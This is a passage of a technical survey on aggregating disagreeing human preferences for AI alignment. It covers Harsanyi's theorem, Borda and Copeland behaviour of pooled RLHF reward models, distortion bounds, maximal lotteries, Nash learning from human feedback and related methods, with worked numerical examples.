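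One reply is to count the unfairness as part of the outcomes. Suppose the second patient's utility is −0.2 instead of 0 if they miss out without ever having had a chance. Giving the kidney straight to the first patient then scores 0.8 and the coin flip still scores 1, so the sum favours the flip and every axiom can be kept. This reply works only if unfairness is bad for someone. Anyone who thinks the flip is better even though neither patient gains from it must also reject the unanimity condition.

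Another reply concerns what the group does after the coin lands. If the coin favours the first patient, the group can hand over the kidney or flip again. A group that always prefers flipping to choosing directly would flip forever. The natural answer is that the second patient has now had a fair chance, but this makes the history of the draw part of the outcome, as in the first reply.

Equality raises a similar problem for the unanimity condition. Suppose x and y are both the right dose. In the first of the two flips for Ann and Bob, they end up equally well off however the coin lands. In the second, one of them always gets the right dose and the other a wrong one. Each person's chances are the same in both flips, so Harsanyi's condition implies that the flips are equally good. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to disagree.

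*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that would act on the preferences of humanity, argues that Harsanyi's axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition that the AI's utility function needs a separate term for equality. Our intuitions are mostly about dividing goods, and a sum of utilities already favours dividing them fairly widely if each extra unit benefits a person less when they already have plenty. This answers people who want money divided more equally, but not those who object to the second flip, where the utilities themselves are unequal.

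Unanimity is also less convincing when people disagree about the facts. Suppose Ann gains from a trial only if a drug works, and Bob only if it fails. Both may support the trial because Ann is sure the drug works and Bob is sure it fails, but one of them must be wrong. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that everyone accepts the same probabilities.

### Sen's objection and attitudes to inequality

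Sen's objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not measure well-being affects how a group should treat inequality. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to 4.47, but if one has 10 and the other has 0, the total is only 3.16. The sum of utilities favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is 10 in both. Maximising that sum is therefore prioritarian rather than utilitarian, because it treats a benefit as mattering more the worse off its recipient is.

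Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that Harsanyi's theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism, but they think it still shows something important. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, each person also prefers 5 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 10 or 0. The theorem therefore ties the group's attitude to inequality to the individuals' attitude to risk. One could complete Harsanyi's argument by showing that the right attitude to risk is neutrality, so that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected well-being.

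Risk neutrality about well-being is implausible at first sight, because it makes a coin flip between doubling one's well-being and losing it all as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. If well-being is comparable between people and it doesn't matter who has which level, the theorem requires everyone to have the same utility function for well-being, and so the same attitude to risk. They argue that neutrality is the least arbitrary attitude for everyone to share, since any degree of caution would need a reason why it was not slightly higher or lower.

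## What a single fitted reward does when raters disagree

Adding utilities requires knowing each rater's utilities, but RLHF usually records only which of two responses a rater chose. Engineers pool everyone's choices and fit one Bradley–Terry reward to them, as if they all came from the same person. When raters disagree, the fitted reward still gives every response a number, so it combines their preferences in some way, even if nobody intended it to. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers who want to stay neutral about how to combine preferences often end up with Borda's voting rule.

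### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

Suppose 60% of raters rank the wedding speeches A (funny) ≻ B (moving) ≻ C (short), and the other 40% rank B ≻ C ≻ A. The table shows how often each speech wins and its Borda score if its two rivals come up equally often.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 |
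| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 |

A is the first choice of most raters and beats both rivals, but the fitted reward puts B first.

To see why, consider what happens to the logistic loss if we raise B's reward slightly. Let q be the fitted probability that B beats some rival, and P the share of raters who prefer B to that rival. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − q on each comparison that B wins and rises at a rate of q on each one it loses, so on average it changes at a rate of

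(1 − P) × q − P × (1 − q) = q − P

At the best fit, these changes must cancel out across B's rivals, because otherwise moving B's reward would reduce the loss further. The average of q therefore equals the average of P, which is B's Borda score. In the example, the best fit gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0.31 and −1.24. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. Both predictions are far from the true figures of 40% and 100%, but the predicted and true figures both average 70%.

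Let f(t) be the win rate that the fitted model predicts for a response with reward t against a randomly drawn response, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. Because the logistic curve always rises, f rises with t. Each response's Borda score equals f of its reward, so the response with the higher Borda score always has the higher reward.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a separate reward for each response and a finite best fit. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of averages to a 1929 article on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo. Zermelo and several people who rediscovered the equality assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results, but the argument works for any win rates.

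Training then magnifies the gap between A and B. If the starting policy gives the three speeches equally often and training multiplies their probabilities by exp(10r), the trained policy gives B about 95% of the time and A about 5%, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

A response's Borda score depends on its rivals. If C makes up a share c of the sampled responses, A's Borda score minus B's is

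0.1 − 0.5c

So B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses, and A comes first if C makes up less. The responses usually come from a language model, so a new version of the model that writes fewer short speeches could reverse the order of A and B without any rater changing their mind.

Leaving out a pair can have a larger effect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows this with Condorcet's example, where speech A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the data include A against B and B against C but not A against C, the fitted reward ranks A first. The reward falls by 0.69 from A to B and by another 0.69 from B to C, so it predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when two thirds prefer C. Leaving out A against B instead puts B first, and leaving out B against C puts C first. If all three pairs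 are equally common, the three speeches get equal rewards.

Near-duplicates also change the mix of rivals. Suppose the 60% and 40% groups see one B, one C and four versions of speech A that differ only in a few words. C is now only a sixth of the responses, so if raters have no overall preference among the four versions of A, all four rank above B. Language models often produce near-duplicates because they tend to give the same few answers in different words. Engineers can merge exact copies before training, but Halpern and colleagues point out that it is harder to decide what to do with paraphrases.

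Three of them, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, proposed a remedy in 2025. They represent responses as points in a space and weight each one by the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other sampled response. They then weight each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. If A, B and C each cover a third of the space, the four versions of A split A's third, so C keeps its weight and B comes first again.

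With these weights and a penalty on large rewards, a near-duplicate provably gets almost the same reward as the original and barely changes the other rewards. The proof assumes that preferences change gradually between similar answers. The result also depends on how the designer measures distance between answers. Two answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a medicine are almost identical as text, but treating them as duplicates would be a serious mistake.

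### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Engineers sometimes collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every win rate then becomes 0% or 100%, so a response's Borda score is the share of its rivals that it beats in a majority vote. This changes the voting rule from Borda count to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by their number of majority wins.

In the 60–40 example, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. But it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority. In Condorcet's example, all three speeches tie with one win each. Majority labels also remove the variation that gave the reward its spacing, so when they form a consistent ranking, as in the 60–40 example, they cause the same problem as a perfectly consistent labeller.

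If each pair has only one label, that label comes from a random rater instead of the majority. If a different rater judges each of the three pairs, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and B wins both with probability 0.4 × 1 = 40%. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. So B comes first slightly more often than A, although a majority prefers A. A reward model that averages over many similar prompts would move back towards the Borda ranking.

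### Rewards limited to a few features

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward at least respects unanimity. If every rater has a consistent ranking and prefers X to Y, then X beats every other response at least as often as Y does, so it has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model has to calculate rewards from features rather than fit a separate number for each response, and this can break the guarantee.

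A simple kind of reward model uses a pretrained language model to turn each response into a list of features, then learns one weight for each feature. Suppose the features are humour and emotion, each scored from 0 to 10. Of the raters, 60% care only about humour and 40% only about emotion. They compare every pair of the following speeches equally often:

| Speech | Humour | Emotion | Fitted reward |
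|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 10 | −0.24 |
| X | 0.2 | 2 | −0.04 |
| Y | 0.1 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 0.31 |

X is both funnier and more moving than Y, so everyone prefers it, but the fitted reward puts Y higher. The best fit adds about 0.031 for each point of humour and subtracts about 0.024 for each point of emotion. The penalty on emotion comes mainly from the comparisons with W. Most raters prefer X and Y to W because X and Y are very slightly funnier, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points in humour has almost no effect on the reward. The fit accounts for these votes by penalising emotion, which also lowers X relative to Y.

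The features in this example can express every rater's preferences. Each group's own weights would rank X above Y, and the error appears only when we fit one set of weights to both groups.

In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that such failures are possible for a broad family of loss functions that includes the logistic loss. Halpern and colleagues report that Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy later extended the result to more complex reward models. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy also showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can guarantee that the reward respects unanimous preferences. These theorems don't establish how often failures occur. Many reward models also train their features along with the weights, which makes them more flexible than the one in the example.

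### What a more detailed representation can fix

Dong and colleagues measure separately how much error comes from limited features and how much from disagreement that no reward can fit. They start with the excess loss, which is the reward's average logistic loss minus the lowest loss that any prediction of the raters' choices could achieve. For each pair of responses, let

- p be the share of raters who prefer the first response
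- p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the reward model
- q be the probability that the reward predicts

Then

excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term, the embedding loss, is the information lost by treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the reward fits what remains. The split is exact because q is the same for all pairs that look the same, so only the average of p over those pairs affects how well q fits.

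They illustrate it with a cycle in which each response beats the next two thirds of the time. If the reward model can't tell A from C, it averages B's one third against A and two thirds against C, which gives 50%. Equal rewards fit this perfectly. If it can tell all three apart, it sees the cycle, which no reward fits, and the best reward is still equal for all three. If we draw both responses in each pair at random, the losses are:

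| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C look the same | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| All three look different | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

More detail moves loss from one column to the other without changing the total. Dong and colleagues argue that richer representations can make a reward model worse, and that an intermediate level of detail is often best. This doesn't follow from the decomposition alone. If a finer representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, a reward built on the finer one can match any reward built on the coarser one. The extra detail therefore can't increase the total loss when the reward is fitted exactly to the whole population's preferences.

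Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²C

The first term uses e, the average squared difference between p and p̃. As the representation becomes more detailed, e cannot increase. In the second term, C is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least ½ + δ, weighted so that lopsided majorities count less. The designer chooses the margin δ, and ℓ is the log-odds of a majority of ½ + δ. With δ = 1/6, the bound in the example is 0.037 for the coarse representation and 0.012 for the fine one, while the actual loss is 0.038 for both. Changes in the bound can therefore be a poor guide to changes in the loss.

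The theorem applies only to rewards whose gaps are no larger than the log-odds of the pooled choices. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the best fit for the 60–40 example violates it. The fitted gap between A and C is 1.24, and the log-odds of A over C are 0.41.

The experiments used data on jokes (from the Jester dataset), data on sushi, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench. All items that looked the same received the same reward. On all three datasets, adding dimensions to the embeddings lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

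That last result probably comes from how they fitted the rewards, since an exact fit to the total loss would rule it out. In the DPO results, for example, they kept one policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group instead of finding the best reward for each representation. Richer features can also make a model overfit when data are limited, but that would happen even if all raters agreed.

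Training the representation and the reward together doesn't reliably find the best balance either. In a ten-round simulation that alternated between fitting the reward and making high-reward responses more common, the total excess loss grew over the rounds. This process can provably settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. Any difference in reward keeps shifting the mix of responses even if the raters are unanimous, so this has little to do with disagreement.

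### How much utility the pooled reward can lose

A single reward can fit raters' choices well without selecting what is best for them. Suppose that every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model and has a utility gap of 1 between two responses. The better response then wins 73% of comparisons. It wins the same share if 46% of raters have a gap of 20 and the rest are indifferent, even though the average gap is then about 9.

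Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises with any nonlinear link function. If the function were linear, doubling a gap would double its effect on the win rate, so the average gap could be recovered from the pooled rate. The logistic curve flattens, so once a rater nearly always picks the same response, a stronger preference hardly changes the data.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang work out how much utility this can cost in the worst case, measured by distortion. They assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater chooses x over y with probability

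1 / (1 + e^(−η(u(x) − u(y))))

A higher η means raters choose more consistently. When η is large and RLHF has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, its worst-case distortion is at least about η and at most a constant times η². If each rater supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

An example with two speeches shows why consistency makes the problem worse. Suppose η is 20, and 31% of raters have utility 1 for the funny speech and 0 for the short one, while 69% have utility 0 for the funny speech and 0.05 for the short one. The first group always picks the funny speech, and the second picks the short one 73% of the time. The short speech wins 50.4% of all comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks it first. But the funny speech has an average utility of 0.31, about nine times the short speech's 0.035. More consistent raters could produce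 the same votes with an even weaker preference for the short speech.

Like the earlier distortion bounds, these describe the worst case. Researchers are still debating how much the bounds matter. A 2026 follow-up by Kazusato Oko and colleagues, for example, is subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

Asking each rater for more than one comparison can recover some of the missing information. If a pair splits 50–50, the raters may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one response and half the other. Asking the same people about a second, similar pair can tell these cases apart, because indifferent raters will often switch sides and those with strong preferences mostly won't. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions on the form of people's utilities, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences.

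A designer who knows this distribution doesn't have to maximise total utility. Suppose one response gives every rater a utility of 2, while another gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but the product of the two groups' utilities is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. A designer who wants to avoid leaving some people badly off could use the product and choose the first.

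Another option is to fit several rewards. In the 60–40 example, a single reward gets all three win rates wrong, but one reward for each group, weighted by group size, would reproduce them. Halpern and three coauthors developed a method in 2025 that finds a small set of such rewards without first sorting raters into groups. The system can then offer several answers, or pick the reward that best suits a particular user.

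### Compromise or majority

Whether the Borda ranking is a good one depends partly on how strongly people feel. If each rater's utilities for the three speeches are evenly spaced at 1, 0.5 and 0, the average utilities in the 60–40 example are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, which are the same as the Borda scores. So if we have only rankings and no reason to think the gaps between ranks differ in size, the Borda score is a reasonable estimate of average utility.

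Even if the estimate is somewhat off, B has the highest average utility as long as the 60% who prefer A place B at least a third of the way from C up to A. Choosing B makes sense for a wedding, where everyone has to hear the same speech and 40% of the guests would like A least.

The case for A is that most people prefer it to each alternative. Someone who believes in majority rule will find it hard to accept that a short speech nobody ranks first should determine which of the other two wins. Borda's rule also tends to favour bland responses, as Halpern and colleagues note, because a response that some people love and others dislike loses to one that most people find acceptable. In a chat assistant, this could mean cautious answers that nobody especially likes.

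A ranking doesn't show how strongly a rater objects to a response, so some raters may strongly object to the Borda winner, even though it has been described as the response that no group strongly objects to. If the 60% thought B was almost as bad as C, the rankings would be the same and B would still win.

Whether a compromise is appropriate also depends on why raters disagree. It may be right for a matter of taste, but on a question of fact, a middling answer is no more likely to be true just because nobody ranks it last. In that case, better information or more expert raters would help more than either voting rule.

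### What the gaps in a pooled reward measure

When all raters have the same utilities and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is their utility gap. If raters disagree, the response most of them prefer may get the lower reward. In the 60–40 example, B's reward is 0.31 higher than A's, although A wins 60% of their comparisons. The gap depends on how A and B do against all the responses in the sample, so adding near-duplicates or leaving out pairs can change it.

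A large gap may also arise because raters agree on something they care little about, such as a corrected spelling error.

A pooled reward does approximate average utility when everyone's utility gaps are small compared with the noise in their choices. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so the pooled win rates then give the average gaps. Suppose half the raters have utilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. The average gap between A and C is 0.2, and so is the fitted gap, to two decimal places. If the first group's utilities were ten times larger, the average gap would be 2, but the fitted gap would be only about 1.3.

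Even then, the average depends on an assumption about how to compare different people's utilities. Each person's utility is measured relative to the noise in their choices, so pooling the choices gives more influence to raters who answer consistently, whether because they care more, understand the question better or just pay closer attention.

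## Choosing behaviour from pairwise majorities without a reward

A fitted reward reduces a table of pairwise votes to one number per response, and it can rank a response first even when most raters prefer another. A designer can avoid this by choosing the system's behaviour directly from the table. If one response beats every other, it is the obvious choice. If the majorities form a cycle, every response has a majority against it, and the usual proposal is to choose at random with suitable probabilities.

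### Maximal lotteries

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the funny speech (A) to the moving one (B), 60% prefer B to the short one (C), and 65% prefer C to A. Two players each name a speech without seeing the other's choice, and the raters vote between the two speeches. A player's payoff is the margin of victory, which is 0.1 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A.

A player who always names the same speech loses to an opponent who names the one that beats it, so it pays to randomise. If a player names A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the opponent's average payoff is

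- 0.1b − 0.3c for naming A
- 0.2c − 0.1a for naming B
- 0.3a − 0.2b for naming C

All three are zero when a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6. The opponent then gains nothing by naming any speech or mixture of speeches. If both players use these probabilities, neither can do better by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A lottery that no other lottery beats on average in this way is called a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Halpern and colleagues note that later researchers rediscovered it under other names, including the "von Neumann winner".

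In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the highest probability because C beats A by the largest margin, which would tempt an opponent to name C, and only B beats C. A fitted reward would rank B and C equally because both have a Borda score of 52.5%.

If A beats both other speeches, the maximal lottery always picks A. Any lottery that sometimes picks another speech loses to A on average, because it ties with A when it picks A and loses the rest of the time. The same argument applies to any Condorcet winner. In the earlier 60–40 example, A beats both rivals, so the maximal lottery picks A, but the fitted reward ranks B first.

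A maximal lottery always exists, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that linear programming can find one in polynomial time. Exact copies of an option share its probability without affecting the others, but near-copies can change the other options' probabilities. Suppose 50.1% of raters prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. If someone adds a slightly reworded B that 50.1% prefer to A and to the old B, the new version gets all the probability instead.

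An option can even lose probability by gaining votes. Suppose some raters who ranked B just above A swap the two, so that A now beats B with 65% of the votes. A's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The swap weakens B, which beats C, so C's probability rises from 1/6 to 3/8. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list this failure of monotonicity among the drawbacks of maximal lotteries.

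### Nash learning from human feedback

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues turned this game into NLHF, a method for training language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with studying the same kind of learning problem slightly earlier.

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. A preference model can learn that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time, which no reward can fit. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its estimate for one pair doesn't depend on which other pairs are in the data. Leaving out some of those other pairs or adding near-duplicates therefore wouldn't change the estimate, though it can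 change the winner under a fitted reward. With limited data, the model still has to extrapolate to pairs unlike those in its training data.

In the game, each player chooses a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that a response from their policy beats a response from the other player's policy, averaged over prompts. With a single prompt and no penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

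In practice each player also incurs a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policy and the starting policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. If the starting policy gives the three speeches equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are 0.255, 0.416 and 0.329. These are closer overall to the starting policy than 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

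Their training algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

- The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and an opponent writes another. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy.
- The preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins.
- The algorithm makes the first response more likely if this probability is above one half and less likely if it is below, after subtracting the penalty.

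The blended opponent helps training settle down. A policy that trains only against its latest version can go around the cycle, moving from A to C, then to B, then back to A. Its average over time may approach the equilibrium, but using that average would mean storing many copies of a large model. With Nash-MD, the latest policy itself converges. After T updates, its divergence from the equilibrium is at most

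8 / (τ²(T + 1))

With τ = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates. The proof also assumes exact win rates and a separate probability for every response, so it does not directly cover a neural network.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash-MD model to an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. It preferred a model trained only against itself to the RLHF model 48.9% of the time, and one trained only against the starting policy 14.8% of the time. They warn that the experiment does not show that NLHF is better than RLHF, since the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality.

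Later work has focused on making training more stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges with high probability. It also identifies a possible instability in this method and proposes a stabilised version.

### Letting one player answer second

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with a sequential one, called a Stackelberg game. A Leader gives a response, then a Follower sees it and tries to give one that raters prefer. Like NLHF, the method starts from a preference model, but it produces two policies, one for answering and one for improving answers.

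In the speech example, A's worst defeat is 65% to 35% against C, B's is 55% to 45% against A, and C's is 60% to 40% against B. The Leader therefore chooses B and the Follower replies with A. Without a penalty, the Leader has no reason to randomise, because the Follower sees the chosen speech anyway.

The Follower is useful when a person can reject an answer and ask for another. In Condorcet's example, three draws from the Nash policy have a 70% chance of including a given person's favourite speech, while a Leader and Follower go through the whole cycle, so they always reach it. But this works only if there is a cycle. In the 60–40 example, the best reply to A is A, so the 40% who prefer B would never see B.

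Pásztor and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to play both roles. As the Follower, it received the first response and an instruction to improve it. They compared the results with Nash-MD and with RLOO, an RLHF algorithm, after tuning all three. The table shows how strongly a preference model, fitted to the HelpSteer2 data, favoured each method's responses on average:

| | Over the starting model | Over RLOO | Over Nash-MD |
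|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The Leader did about as well as Nash-MD, and the gain came from the Follower, which requires generating a second response. Asking a model to improve an answer is not enough without the training, since Nash-MD's revisions of its own answers scored 49.3% against the originals. No people judged these responses, so the figures measure how well each method optimised for a fitted preference model.

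In a larger test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers. After a correction for length, the win rates were 8.8% for the starting model, 33.4% for a model trained from it with DPO, 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. But on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the Follower scored 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5% and the DPO model's 75.2%. The larger test did not include an NLHF model.

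### Matching the shares of raters

Kim and colleagues object that both RLHF and NLHF can ignore almost half the population. If 50.1% of raters prefer A to B, both methods always choose A without a penalty, and a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the result. Kim and colleagues would rather give each response a probability close to the share of raters who rank it first.

Pairwise votes don't determine that share, but they do limit it. In the cycle, only 35% of raters prefer A to C, so at most 35% can rank A first. More generally, an option's lowest win rate against any rival is an upper limit on its share of first places. For A, B and C, the limits are 35%, 45% and 40%. The method takes pairwise win rates, finds these limits, and makes each option's probability proportional to its limit:

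| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Leader | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional policy | 29% | 38% | 33% |

The limits add up to 1.2, so each speech gets at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of its true share of first places. In the 60–40 example, the limits are 60%, 40% and 0%, so the policy matches the shares exactly.

Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both satisfy proportionality and always choose a Condorcet winner. They add a parameter, β, that shifts probability towards options with higher limits. As β grows, the policy approaches the Leader's choice.

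One test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against a film drawn at random, RLHF's choice won 77.8% of the time, NLHF's 77.1%, and the proportional policy's 59.9%. But the proportional policy gave every film a probability of at least 49% of its share of first places, while RLHF and NLHF each gave at least one film zero probability. When one group misreported its preferences, the probability of its favourite film rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF. With β = 1, the increase was below 0.1 points.

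The proportional policy's benefit was smaller when they trained Qwen2.5-3B and compared the policy with DPO. On one set of prompts, where GPT-4.1 judged answers for readers with different levels of expertise, the worst-served group got 14.3% of its share under the proportional policy and 13.2% under DPO. On a second set, about style, it got 50.1% and 37.9%. DPO's win rate was less than one percentage point higher in both cases.

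Proportionality suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. If 5% of raters prefer a wrong dose of a medicine, a proportional system will recommend that dose 5% of the time.

### Separating a score from a cycle

A preference model that reads two responses together is slow when there are many candidates. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 evaluations, whereas a reward model needs only 100. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe a preference model that processes each response once and can still represent cycles. It learns from ordinary pairwise choices and gives each response a score r and a vector v. The log-odds that people prefer response y to response z are

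r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z)

where c depends on the two vectors and changes sign if we swap the responses. In the simplest version, each vector is a direction on a circle and c is the sine of the angle between them. If three responses have equal scores and lie 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. A fourth response with a score 2 higher beats all three at least 73% of the time, because the sine can never subtract more than 1.

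The earlier General Preference Model, by Zhang and colleagues, used only the vectors. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed vector length, there are some cycles for which such a model cannot represent another response that beats every member of the cycle. Adding a separate score removes this limit.

Like the Hodge decomposition, the formula splits preferences into a ranking and a cycle, but training does not separate them completely. The split requires the vectors to average zero, and in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that r may therefore miss part of the ranking, which the vectors capture instead.

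On RewardBench 2, the researchers' model based on Gemma-2B scored 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best vector-only model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. The researchers emphasise the results on questions with several equally good answers, but the percentages imply there were only about 102 of these, so their model beat the best alternative by one question with each base model. A more flexible model may also predict choices better for reasons unrelated to cycles.

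They then used the preference models to train a language model through self-play, starting with the scores alone and gradually adding the cyclic part. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the resulting model won 46.8% of comparisons. Ordinary self-play won 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry model and 42.1% with a vector-only model. By the third and last round, the cyclic part had only 42% of its full weight, so the result comes mostly from emphasising the ranking.

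### The price of doing without a reward

Randomising can give different answers to two people who ask the same contested question, or to one person who asks it twice. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable where consistency matters. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) defends randomising in a symmetric cycle, where any fixed answer would arbitrarily favour one of three equally large groups.

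Maximal lotteries can also randomise too little. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability even if it beats its closest rival with only 51% of the vote, so every sample gives the same answer. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that repeated sampling from a Nash policy therefore cannot always satisfy nearly everyone, and proposes training for settings where people choose from several answers.

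The usual penalty makes close votes less decisive. If A and B start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, a 50.1% majority for A gives it a probability of only 50.2%, and a 60% majority gives it 73%. These probabilities depend on the designer's choice of τ as well as the votes.

Training is also harder than maximising a fixed reward, because the opponent keeps changing. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such algorithms need conservative updates for the final policy to converge. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard version, which collects new comparisons as it trains, can explore too little. Its losses during training can then grow exponentially with 1/τ. If they grew as e^(1/τ), halving τ from 0.1 to 0.05 would multiply them by about 22,000. Nan and colleagues propose an algorithm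 that explores deliberately and avoids this growth.

A maximal lottery also gives the designer no utilities to use in other decisions. B's probability of 1/2 and C's of 1/6 do not mean that B is three times as good as C, and A's probability can fall when A gains votes. If the designer wants to know whether a speech is worth a 1% risk of offending the guests, raters have to vote on that gamble too. NLHF averages win rates across prompts, so when the penalty forces a trade-off between prompts, a given rise in win rate counts as much for a better poem as for a safer dose.

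The votes also leave out strength of preference. Defenders can reply that, without it, no method has a better worst-case guarantee. Halpern and colleagues report that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved a distortion bound for maximal lotteries under the same Bradley–Terry assumptions as their bounds for RLHF. When the raters' consistency, η, is large, the distortion is at most about η/2, which is at most half of RLHF's worst case and the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater.

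The lottery achieves this because, on average, the response with the highest average utility can win at most half the votes against it. If a rater's utility for that response is higher than for the lottery by d, their probability of voting for it is above one half by at least about d/2. If their utility is lower by d, the probability is below one half by at most ηd/4, because the curve's steepest slope is η/4. The raters' total gains from switching from the lottery to the best response are therefore at most about η/2 times their total losses. Since nobody can lose more than the utility the lottery gives them, the best response has at most about η/2 times the lottery's average utility.

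The guarantee also holds with a penalty if we compare the trained policy only with policies that move no further from the starting policy. But it still allows large losses. In the earlier example with η = 20, the maximal lottery picks the short speech, as the fitted reward does. The funny speech has about nine times the short speech's average utility, which is within the guaranteed factor of about ten.
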